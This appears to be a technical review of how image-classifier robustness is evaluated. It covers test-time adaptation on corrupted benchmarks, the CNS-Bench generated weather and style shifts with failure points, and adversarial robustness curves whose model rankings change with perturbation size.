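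The gain doesn't grow this steeply for every model. On ImageNet-C, *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that TENT raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.7% to 59.2% at level 3, a gain of 19.5 points. Sreeram and colleagues' figures for level 5 imply a gain of 24.7 points, only about a quarter larger.

For CLIP, the gain from adaptation can be smaller at level 5 than at level 4. *Uniformity First* (2025) proposes a method that lowers entropy while keeping the network's representations of different images apart. Its main results are at level 5, but one table covers clean images and all five levels of ImageNet-C. The gain is 0.85 points on clean images, 2.74 at level 1, 4.96 at level 4 and 4.04 at level 5. A reader who assumed the level 5 gain also held at level 1 would overestimate the benefit there by about half, a much smaller error than in the CIFAR-10-C study.

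### Where adaptation helps and where it harms

The averages for CIFAR-10-C combine very different corruptions. TENT gains about 28 points on the three kinds of noise, 15 on blur, 8 on digital corruptions and 5 on weather. In the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity level 5, it raises accuracy from 27.08% to 66.96%.

The methods' average ranking doesn't hold for every corruption. TENT does worse than the unadapted network in six of the 75 conditions: brightness at levels 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at level 1. BN-adapt and EATA also do worse on fog at level 2. The curves of the adapted and unadapted networks cross as severity increases for these four corruptions, while adaptation helps at every level for the other 11.

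Guha Majumdar and Saha report an 8.0% harm rate for TENT, averaged over severity levels. TENT lowers accuracy on four of the 15 corruptions (27%) at level 1 and on none at levels 4 and 5. The same study run only at level 5 would have found no harm.

The losses are small. On brightness at level 1, TENT loses 1.14 points, EATA 0.89 and BN-adapt 0.79. These losses can still matter if most images are nearly clean. Suppose TENT also loses 1.14 points on clean images, and a camera produces only clean batches and batches with average level-1 corruption. TENT then lowers overall accuracy if more than about 78% of the batches are clean. If the corrupted batches are at level 5 instead, the threshold rises to about 96%.

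TENT's accuracy loss under mild corruption is more likely to come mainly from re-estimating μ and σ than from the entropy step. An estimate from 200 test images is less precise than one from the training set. Under strong corruption, the training values are so wrong that a rough estimate is much better, but under mild corruption they are still nearly right. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest instead that the entropy step harms accuracy by sharpening predictions that were already good, while re-estimating the statistics changes little in such cases. Their own figures mostly contradict this. On brightness at level 1, BN-adapt has no entropy step but still loses about 70% as much accuracy as TENT.

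The corruptions and severity levels at which adaptation lowers accuracy differ on other data. TENT still raises a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C's brightness corruption at level 3, from 69.6% to 72.1%. But in Sreeram and colleagues' tests, BN-adapt lowers accuracy on defocus blur at level 5 from 17.9% to 15.1%. Adaptation can therefore do harm at the highest severity too, and an average over corruptions can hide it.

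Adaptation can also have little to correct on shifts outside these benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found no benefit from TENT on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets built by repeating the original data collection. On a much larger shift, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### A method that hardly adapts

EATA's results differ from BN-adapt's by only 0.09 points on average, so its learning step does almost nothing in this study. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to the filter for reliable predictions, but the filter for repeated ones is a more likely cause. It discards an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and the running average of earlier predictions exceeds 0.05. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common.)

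With ten equally common classes, the running average is about 0.1 for each class. Even a completely confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, and a less confident one has a higher similarity. Both are above the threshold of 0.05, so the filter would discard nearly every image after the first batch. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the lowest possible similarity is about 0.03, so confident predictions can pass. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) uses the same threshold on ImageNet, following the EATA paper.

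The inactivity is probably due to the settings. In the July survey, EATA has an average error of 17.8% on CIFAR-10-C at severity level 5, compared with 20.4% for BN-adapt.

### Batch size and long streams

Guha Majumdar and Saha also varied the batch size for six corruptions at levels 3 and 5. BN-adapt improved from 82.27% with batches of 32 to 83.35% with 128 and 83.62% with 512. At the same sizes, TENT rose from 83.82% to 85.06% and then fell to 84.77%. Larger batches give better statistics but leave TENT fewer updates, since 10,000 images make 79 batches of up to 128 but only 20 of up to 512. This may explain TENT's drop, but the study didn't vary the number of updates separately to test this.

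Very small batches reduce accuracy more. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, report that BN-adapt scores 79.1% with batches of 64 and 75.1% with batches of 10, both at level 5. This 4-point loss hardly matters at level 5, because the unadapted network scores only 56.5%. The same loss at level 1 would cancel BN-adapt's average gain of 3.47 points, but neither study tested small batches at level 1.

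Long streams are a greater risk for TENT because its changes to γ and β accumulate. But Guha Majumdar and Saha ran it on 256 batches of six level-5 corruptions without a reset and found no collapse. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, TENT scored 76.37%, up from 74.37% the first time.

That stream was probably too short to reveal the problem. Sójka and colleagues repeated the full level-5 sequence of CIFAR-10-C 20 times, or about 47,000 batches of 64 images. TENT's average accuracy fell to 20.1%, far below the unadapted network's, while BN-adapt stayed at 79.1%.

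Some damage appears within a single pass through the 15 corruptions. The July survey reports the same average errors as Guha Majumdar and Saha for the unadapted network and BN-adapt, but its error for TENT is 20.7% rather than their 18.6%, probably because TENT carries its changes from one corruption to the next in the survey's protocol. Even at level 5, TENT can do harm on brightness, the eleventh corruption in the sequence, where its error is 12.2%, against 9.3% without adaptation.

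The effect of severity can also reverse in long streams. Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million images with two gradually changing corruptions at a time. They adjusted the strengths so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would score about 34%, 17% or 2% throughout a stream. TENT ended up below the unadapted network at all three levels. ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on parameter changes, scored 41.4% on the easiest streams, compared with 34.1% for the unadapted network. On the middle streams it scored only 1.1%, compared with 17.3%. On the usual level-5 sequence, which is a tenth as long, ETA scored 43.8% and showed no sign of collapse.

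## CNS-Bench and gradual changes of weather and style

Changing one number in a program makes the fog in ImageNet-C thicker, but a collection of real photographs has no such setting. Most benchmarks of realistic images therefore record a shift, such as snow, only as present or absent. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to vary snow, fog, painting style and other shifts gradually, and found that the ranking of classifiers can change with the strength of the shift.

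### Realistic images without a scale

Each earlier method of making benchmark images has a drawback. Photographs are realistic, but someone has to find and label them, and the amount of snow in each one is fixed. Corruption programs can apply an effect at any strength, but the weather they produce isn't convincing. 3D rendering combines realism with fine control, but only for objects that someone has modelled. Text-to-image generators need only a prompt, but "a fox in snow" doesn't specify how much snow, and adding "in snow" can also change the fox's pose and surroundings.

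Street-scene images with graded weather already existed. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) added simulated rain to driving photos at several rates in millimetres per hour. ESPNet, a network that labels every pixel of a scene, ranked among the top three of six in clear weather but last at 200 mm per hour, where it had lost 85% of its performance. CNS-Bench extends the idea to everyday objects and animals, and to artistic styles, which have no physical unit.

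### How the images are made

CNS-Bench generates its pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps while following a text prompt. These pictures differ from ImageNet's photos, which is itself a distribution shift. To reduce it, Dünkel and colleagues replaced each class name with a learned "word", a list of numbers that makes the model fit ImageNet's photos of that class more closely. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised 68% of the pictures made with ordinary class names and 74% of those made with the learned words.

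A small adapter then adds the shift. It consists of changes θ_LoRA to the generator's weights θ, multiplied by a number s:

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

Here s is the shift degree. At s = 0 the generator is unchanged. Training pushes the adapted generator towards

p_θ*(X | c) ∝ p_θ(X | c) · p_θ(X | c₊)^η

where X is an image, c a class such as "fox", c₊ the same class with the shift ("fox in heavy snow") and η a fixed weight. The adapted generator therefore favours images that fit both descriptions. Snow settles differently on a fox and on a school bus, so the researchers trained a separate adapter for every combination of 100 classes and 14 shifts, 1,400 in all.

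CNS-Bench switches the adapter on only for the last 75% of the steps. The early steps fix the layout, so pictures that start from the same noise show much the same object in the same position as the snow increases.

The researchers checked how well s works as a scale in two ways. According to CLIP, raising s by 0.5 made the picture match the description of the shift better in 73% of cases. People said they could clearly identify the shift in 24% of the pictures at s = 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. The scale seems to put whole test sets in the right order, but it is less reliable for single pictures, and equal steps in s don't produce equal visible changes.

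### Removing pictures that no longer show the class

A strong adapter can distort a saxophone beyond recognition, and a classifier shouldn't be penalised for misclassifying the result. Dünkel and colleagues filter out such pictures with four comparisons. Two use CLIP to compare the picture with descriptions of the class, one that mentions the shift and one that doesn't. The other two compare it with its unshifted version, using CLIP and DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. The filter removes a picture if two of the four matches are poor.

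The researchers tested this filter on pictures in snow and in cartoon style, for which graduate students had labelled the difficult cases. It removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed their class (the true positive rate) and 12% of those that still did (the false positive rate). A filter based only on CLIP's text comparison removed 90% of the bad pictures but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good pictures were hard to classify, so removing them made the drop in accuracy look smaller than it was.

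In a user study of the finished benchmark, 3 of 300 randomly chosen pictures (1%) did not show their class. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%. The bad pictures may also be unevenly spread across strengths. All strengths have the same number of pictures, so if the overall rate is 1% and every bad picture is at s = 2.5, they make up 6% of that level. Most of the tested classifiers lose between 5 and 19 points there.

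The filter also affects which objects the benchmark contains. The researchers generated 70,000 series of six pictures, one at s = 0 and one at each of five levels from 0.5 to 2.5. They kept a series only if all six pictures passed, which left 32,028 series, or 192,168 pictures. Every level therefore shows the same objects, as in the experiments with noisy digits. But the 46% they kept show objects that stayed recognisable at full strength, and these may well be easier for classifiers too.

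### Rankings at different strengths

Eight of the 14 shifts are styles, such as cartoon, painting, graffiti and plush toy, and six are weather or air conditions: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on them. Their main comparison covers five architectures of broadly similar size, all trained on ImageNet:

- ResNet-152, an older convolutional network
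- ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network
- ViT, the standard vision transformer
- DeiT3, a vision transformer with a newer training recipe
- VMamba, a state-space model, which processes an image as a sequence of patches without a transformer's attention mechanism

CNS-Bench ranks the models by how much accuracy each loses relative to s = 0. Under painting style, ViT loses the least at low strength but falls behind the other models at high strength. Under cartoon style, the ranking is the same at every strength, although the models lose far more accuracy. A single strength level would be enough to rank the models under cartoon style but not under painting style.

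To avoid reading too much into small differences, the researchers give two models the same rank if the one-sigma confidence intervals of their accuracies overlap. (A one-sigma interval extends one standard error to either side of the estimate.) This test is fairly lenient, because if the errors of two equally good models were independent, it would declare one of them better about 16% of the time. But the models classify the same pictures, so their errors probably rise and fall together, which makes false differences rarer.

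As on ImageNet-C, models can rank differently by lost accuracy than by accuracy. Averaged over the benchmark, ViT recognises 87% of the unshifted pictures and the other four models recognise 89% to 93%, so at low shift strengths ViT can lose the least accuracy and still be the least accurate. In the painting result, the curves of lost accuracy cross, but ViT probably recognises fewer paintings than the other models at nearly every strength. Someone choosing a classifier would usually care more about accuracy than about lost accuracy.

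The supplement to *CNS-Bench* lists accuracies averaged over all 14 shifts, and here some models do change places (figures in %):

| Model | s = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| VMamba | 91 | 91 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 |
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 73 |
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
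| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, not fine-tuned | 87 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 93 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

Among the five main architectures, only ConvNeXt and VMamba switch order. ConvNeXt leads by two points on unshifted images and trails by one at s = 2.5, but the table is rounded to whole points, so the one-point gap could be close to zero.

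The differences involving CLIP are much larger. ResNet-50 beats the CLIP network without fine-tuning by four points on unshifted images, but falls behind it at s = 1.5 and trails by ten points at s = 2.5. The fine-tuned CLIP network ties with ConvNeXt up to s = 1, then leads by two, four and seven points as the shift increases. A benchmark fixed at s = 1 would not have shown this lead.

The filter may have helped CLIP, though. Three of its four comparisons use CLIP's representations, so it tends to remove pictures that CLIP matches poorly with their class. It removes the most pictures at high strengths, where CLIP's advantage appears. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained models out of the filter to avoid favouring such models, but this doesn't stop the filter from favouring CLIP over them.

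### Conclusions that still rest on averages

Dünkel and colleagues encourage others to report accuracy at several strengths instead of a single number, but they base several of their own conclusions on relative corruption error, the ImageNet-C score for lost accuracy, averaged over levels and shifts. They conclude that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks because VMamba has the lowest relative corruption error of the five architectures (0.574, compared with 0.610 for DeiT3 and 0.686 for ConvNeXt). ConvNeXt is slightly better than VMamba (0.359 against 0.371) on ordinary corruption error, which counts all mistakes.

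CNS-Bench also concludes that self-supervised pre-training, which uses images without labels, improves robustness more than supervised training on a larger dataset. For one transformer architecture, the relative errors of the self-supervised models are 0.636 for DINOv1, 0.669 for MoCo v3 and 0.732 for MAE, compared with 0.722 for supervised pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k. MAE is thus no better than the supervised model. The supplement lists 0.676 for DINOv1, which would put it behind MoCo v3. The same entry also appears to contain an error, because accuracy is 84% at both s = 2 and s = 2.5 while the listed loss shrinks from 7 points to 4.

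### Failure points

Because each series shows one object at increasing strength, the researchers can also ask when a classifier first gets that object wrong. They define the failure point of an image as

s = min{ S : f(X(S)) ≠ c }

where X(S) is the picture at strength S, f(X(S)) is the classifier's answer and c is the correct class. The failure point belongs to a single image, whereas a breaking point belongs to a model's whole performance curve. If many images have their failure points at about the same strength, the model has a breaking point there.

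Under snow, failures accumulate gradually as the shift strength s rises, while under cartoon style most occur near s = 1.5. Models can also differ under the same shift. With painting style, DeiT3's failures increase gradually, while ConvNeXt's rise sharply at s = 1.5. For cartoon style, a test at s = 1 would suggest that the models perform well, and a test at s = 2 would suggest that they don't, but neither would show that most of the change happens in between.

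The collapse under cartoon style may overstate how badly classifiers fail at recognition. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may be answering "comic book", which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The benchmark counts that answer as an error for a cartoon fox, even though it correctly describes something about the picture. The image generator could also explain some of the suddenness of the collapse, because the share of pictures in which people clearly see the shift doubles between s = 1 and s = 1.5.

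Failure points add information to an accuracy curve only if a classifier sometimes gets an image right again after its first failure. If it never does, the failure points follow directly from the accuracies. For ResNet-50, 9 of every 100 series would then fail at s = 0, and another 1, 1, 4, 5 and 8 would fail for the first time at the five levels. But if a classifier misses a fox at s = 1.5 and recognises it again at s = 2, the accuracy at s = 2 doesn't reflect the earlier failure, which matters to someone who needs correct answers throughout a snowfall. It is unclear whether the researchers' histograms count only first failures, since they also say that each bar counts the wrongly classified images at that strength, which could include images that had already failed.

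### Comparison with real photographs

To compare the generated weather with real weather, Dünkel and colleagues used *OOD-CV* (2021), a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object in unusual poses, shapes, textures, contexts or weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on its training photos and tested it on the real weather photos and on generated pictures of the same ten kinds of object.

On the generated pictures, accuracy stays at about 95% up to s = 1.5 and starts to fall at s = 2, with fog lowering it the most. Even at the strongest setting, it remains above the 68.4% measured on the 500 real weather photos. (These adapters were active for 85% of the steps instead of 75%, so the strengths don't correspond exactly to those in the main benchmark.) The generated pictures suggest that mild weather barely affects accuracy, but a reader who had only the figure for real photos might conclude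 that bad weather lowers it by about 27 points.

Dünkel and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on real photos to other differences that accompany the weather, such as image quality, image size and noise. Some of the objects are also partly hidden or cut off. Their example photos make this explanation plausible but don't measure how much each cause contributes. The generated weather may also be milder than real weather, or the generated objects may be easier to recognise. Measuring the network's accuracy on clear-weather photos of similar quality would help separate these explanations.

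Fog gives the lowest accuracy in the real photos too, at 62.5%, against 66.2% for rain and 70.3% for snow. This agreement is weak evidence, because only 24 photos show fog, so the standard error of the fog accuracy is about 10 points. CLIP also assigned the fog, rain and snow labels, because the original collection recorded only "weather".

### Limits of generated pictures

Snow usually appears with other changes in the pictures a generator learns from, so an adapter for snow may also change the light or the background, and a classifier could fail because of those changes. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended shift. This makes s less meaningful, just as larger snow-covered cars did in the Canadian driving data, although keeping the layout fixed reduces the problem.

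It is also uncertain how far results on generated pictures carry over to photographs, though the researchers offer some evidence that they do. Training a ResNet-50 further on a mix of their pictures and ImageNet photos raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real artworks, toys and other renditions, from 27.3% to 37.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos by two points. This is stronger evidence that the generated styles are realistic than that the generated weather is. The researchers also tested versions of ConvNeXt and DeiT3 on seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, which doesn't use an image generator, and the models' ranking by lost accuracy changed across levels there too.

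*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that a classifier could distinguish a different set of synthetic images from real images with matching content, and do so with high confidence. Still, a model's error on one set somewhat predicted its error on the other. For CNS-Bench, this suggests that large differences between models are more reliable than the exact shift strength at which two models' curves meet.

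Changing one thing at a time is still difficult, even with better image generators. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses newer image models to build graded series and discards those with severe artefacts or unintended edits, but still calls a fully controlled benchmark a challenge. Leinberger (2026), in the master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, prefers 3D rendering because it can change one factor and hold everything else constant. The thesis cites CNS-Bench on the value of locating failure points, but tests fog only as present or absent, not at graded levels.

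### Work from 2026

No study from 2026 seems to repeat the CNS-Bench experiments, but several address the same problem. In *SeFaR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) point out that generated benchmarks test changes chosen in advance and don't show which features cause failures. They use a method that searches for such features, and found, for example, that a dust storm can stop a network from detecting large rocks on Mars. This helps researchers choose which kinds of shift to test, but they still need to test each kind at a range of strengths.

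Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, measure difficulty by the number of edits to an image. For example, they might put a dragonfly in front of a blurred pond, then surround it with tiny planets, then perch it on a teacup. Accuracy falls as the edits accumulate. After each round, however, the method keeps the edit that is hardest for a chosen test network, so images with three edits have also gone through three rounds of selection for difficulty. The number of edits therefore doesn't measure the degree of shift alone, and we can't tell from the decline how much accuracy would fall because of the added content alone.

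In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) use a measure similar to the failure point for vehicle detection. They increase the strength of simulated weather until a detector fails on an image, then average this first-failure strength over all images. The average is easy to compare between detectors, but it doesn't show whether failures are spread out or bunched together, which the histograms in CNS-Bench were meant to show.

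CNS-Bench also treats each kind of weather separately, although fog and darkness often occur together. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) varies up to three conditions at once on 7,481 street photos. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera through its simulated fog is exp(−0.06·s·d), where s is the fog level and d is the distance in metres. At 50 metres, this share is 22% for s = 0.5 and 5% for s = 1, so the fog scale has a physical meaning that the adapter weight in CNS-Bench lacks.

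The researchers scored three detectors by F1, which penalises both missed vehicles and false detections, and required a score of at least 0.65:

| Detector | Clear weather | Fog at 0.5, low light at 1.0 | Share of 4,201 conditions with F1 of at least 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 72% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 54% |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 12% |

The ranking reverses completely in the foggy, dark condition, although the last two detectors are almost tied. The best detector in clear weather is the only one that misses the requirement there. A benchmark fixed at that condition would also mislead, because YOLO11s meets the requirement in far more of the tested conditions than either rival. One detector's results also predict another's poorly. When the researchers used one detector's pass-or-fail boundary to predict where a second detector would pass, 34.5%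 of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 1% when they used measurements of the second detector.

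## Adversarial robustness at a single perturbation size

Unlike noise, snow or cartoon style, an adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that an attacker designs to make a particular network fail. It is often too small for people to notice. Researchers usually test networks against perturbations up to one maximum size, and the ranking of the networks can depend on that size.

### A worst-case shift in place of a typical one

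A norm measures the size of a perturbation by combining the changes to an image's pixel values into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The threshold ε is the largest perturbation size that a test allows. With ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

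The robust error at ε is the share of test images for which at least one perturbation of size up to ε leads to a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the remaining share. An image counts as an error even if the network classifies it correctly under nearly all of these perturbations.

Here the norm corresponds to the kind of shift, and ε to its degree. A corruption benchmark measures performance under a typical shift of a given degree, while robust error measures it under the worst shift for each image, as in the regression example. Every perturbation allowed at a small threshold is also allowed at a larger one, so robust error never falls as ε grows, and a test at the largest relevant threshold gives the worst-case performance over the whole range. But two networks' errors can still rise at different rates and cross, so which network has the lower error can depend on ε.

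### Robustness curves

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed treating robustness as a function of ε. Their robustness curve is

r(ε) = P(some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ y)

where x is an image, y its correct label and f(x′) the network's answer to the altered image. At ε = 0 the curve gives the ordinary error. For every image there is a smallest perturbation that causes a wrong answer, and r(ε) is the share of images for which that perturbation is no larger than ε. Finding it for each image therefore yields the whole curve.

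The shape of the curve can depend on the norm. For a linear classifier, a different norm only stretches or compresses the curve along the ε axis. For a classifier whose boundary is a parabola, Göpfert and colleagues placed all the data at the same ℓ2 distance from the boundary. The ℓ2 curve then jumps from 0 to 1 at a single threshold, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves rise in steps, because the distances differ under those norms. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes.)

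*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives a toy example in which the robust error curves of two classifiers cross. One classifier has a smooth boundary and the other a winding one, and both separate two groups of points perfectly. Half of the points lie within ε of the smooth boundary and the other half lie more than 2ε away, so its robust error is 50% at both ε and 2ε. Every point lies between ε and 2ε from the winding boundary, so its robust error is 0% at ε and 100% at 2ε. Which classifier looks far better therefore depends on the threshold, and averaging over the two thresholds gives both the same error of 50%.

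### The order of four training methods on CIFAR-10

Risse and colleagues found similar reversals among published networks. They tested five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, with these robust errors:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| KW | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
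| MMR + AT | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| MMR-UNIV | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training fits the network to perturbed images that an attack finds during training. KW minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. MMR + AT combines adversarial training with a term that pushes the network's decision boundaries away from the training images. MMR-UNIV pushes the boundaries away in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms at once.

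Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255, but ranks third of the four robust methods at 4/255 and last at 8/255. KW moves from third place to first. All three thresholds are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use.

Adversarial training ranks last at 8/255, but this means little because it trails MMR-UNIV by only one point. Its reversal against KW is much clearer, as it goes from 5 points ahead to 11 and then 19 points behind. However, the table includes only one network per method, and the errors are lower bounds because an attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the network. If the attack worked less well against KW than against the others, the table would overstate KW's relative robustness.

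In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues observed a crossover between other networks. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that trades accuracy on clean images against robustness, was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training at a perturbation size of ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Both sizes are above the usual 8/255 (about 0.03), so a test at 8/255 would not have revealed the reversal.

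Their results also show that a method's name doesn't determine where its curve lies. At 8/255, under an attack that takes many small steps, their adversarially trained network kept 48.3% accuracy and a network trained with a method from the same family as KW kept 34.3%. This is the reverse of the order in the table. Much of the gap is probably because the first network was trained for perturbations of up to 8/255 and the second for up to 2/255.

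### Any order on any list of thresholds

The toy example has one crossover, but there can be as many as one likes. Risse and colleagues state that for any two disjoint sets of thresholds, there are data and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower robust error at every threshold in one set and the higher at every threshold in the other. Their proof covers finite sets, which is enough for benchmarks. (The statement fails for some infinite sets. No two curves could swap order between all the fractions and all the irrational numbers, because curves that never fall can't alternate so finely.)

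The construction needs only a number line. Suppose the first set of thresholds is 1 and 3, and the second is 2 and 4. Classifier F puts its boundary at 0 and classifier G puts its boundary at 10. Both assign everything to the left of their boundary to class A and everything else to class B. The data are four points of class A, two at −1.5 and two at −3.5, and three points of class B, one at 10.5 and two at 12.5. Both classifiers are right about all seven, but the A points are close only to F's boundary and the B points only to G's. Counting the points within reach of each boundary gives the robust errors:

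| Threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| G | 1/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

F is better at 1 and 3, and G is better at 2 and 4. Adding pairs of points further out extends the alternation as far as desired.

This means we cannot, in general, infer how two classifiers rank at one threshold from how they rank at others. Even if one network ranks higher at ten thresholds, it may rank lower at an eleventh between them. But the theorem doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way, because it uses data constructed only to produce the crossovers.

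The sizes of two classifiers' errors at a few thresholds can sometimes show which is more robust between those thresholds, even when their ranking alone can't. Robust error never falls as the threshold rises, so if one classifier's error at a lower threshold exceeds another's at a higher threshold, the first is worse everywhere in between. In the CIFAR-10 table, standard training has an error of 0.60 at 1/255, above KW's 0.57 at 4/255, and 0.99 at 4/255, above KW's 0.73 at 8/255. Measurements at these three thresholds therefore place KW's measured curve below that of standard training from 1/255 to 8/255, but they are not enough to locate the crossover between KW and adversarial training.

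### Training fitted to the tested threshold

Risse and colleagues reviewed how 22 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported adversarial robustness. Twelve gave results for a single perturbation threshold, five for a few, and five examined thresholds extensively. Three of the last five analysed randomised smoothing, a technique that adds noise to the input and automatically produces a guaranteed safe distance for each image.

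A developer whose network will be tested at only one threshold, ε, has a reason to optimise for it. Training could move the decision boundaries until most images lie slightly more than ε away from them, which would give a low error at ε and a steep rise at slightly larger perturbations. Risse and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in networks trained with MMR + AT at a threshold of 0.1 on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, where both robustness curves change slope at about 0.1. They say only that the change could indicate overfitting, and they mention no such change for CIFAR-10 or traffic signs.

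More direct evidence that researchers tune training to the test comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which varied the perturbation size in training while keeping the test at 8/255. Raising the training perturbation size to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy from 50.8% to 51.8% and reduced accuracy on clean images from 84.9% to 83.6%. The gain was small but nearly closed the gap to TRADES.

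Specialisation is stronger in certified training, which aims to produce networks that are provably robust. *Certified Training* (2022) reports that earlier methods typically did well at either small or large perturbation sizes, but not both. On CIFAR-10, two of them were only slightly worse than SABR, the paper's new method, at 2/255. At 8/255, they reached provable accuracies of 27.5% and 27.9%, against 35.1% for SABR. SABR did best at both sizes, so specialisation is avoidable.

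*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares three differently trained networks and calls adversarial robustness "highly budget-specific", where the budget is ε. But the network trained at ε = 0.2 kept substantial robustness at larger values of ε, so robustness evidently doesn't always collapse just beyond the training value.

### The case for a fixed threshold

The main argument for using a single threshold is that it makes results comparable. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up public leaderboards, each with one threshold. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the threshold is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is 0.5 for CIFAR images. They took these values from earlier papers, where researchers had chosen them so that no permitted perturbation should change an image's true label.

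They were more concerned about weak attacks than about the choice of ε. The original paper for one defence reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, the benchmark's standard set of four attacks, reduced it to 18.5%, and repeating one of the four from more random starting points reduced it to 7.4%. This 45-point error is larger than any gap between robust methods in the CIFAR-10 table. Testing at one value of ε with strong attacks can therefore be more informative than testing at many values with weak ones.

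The fixed threshold also lets readers track progress across papers, which they couldn't do if each paper picked its own ε. In the leaderboard data that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rises from 53.1% for TRADES, published in 2019, to 73.7% for the best network from 2024. This is a sound measure of progress at 8/255, but it doesn't show which network to choose for perturbations of another size.

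Researchers disagree about whether 8/255 is the right size. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls it unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognised nearly all the images that AutoAttack had altered at that size.

The same ε can also be a mild shift on one dataset and an extreme one on another. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes and found 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. Once ε reaches half of this distance, no classifier can be robust on both of the two closest images, because the image halfway between them is within ε of both and can receive only one label. This limit is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 and about 9/255 for the traffic signs.

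### Thresholds and crossovers in recent work

RobustBench still uses one threshold per leaderboard, and much recent work follows it. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) runs its ℓ∞-limited attacks only at 8/255 and lists the lack of other thresholds among its limitations. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), the main experiments use 4/255, and repeating them at 8/255 did not change the overall trends. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) instead recommends curves, because papers that use different single-point measures are hard to compare. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255 gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. A curve would at least show how many images fail at much smaller perturbations.

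Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested whether the robustness curves of newer networks still cross. They measured these curves for 20 robust networks on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. When they ranked the networks at ten perturbation sizes, 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, and all 10 moved by at least two places on ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm. These counts may exaggerate the instability, because nearly every network fails at very large perturbation sizes, where tiny differences decide the ranks.

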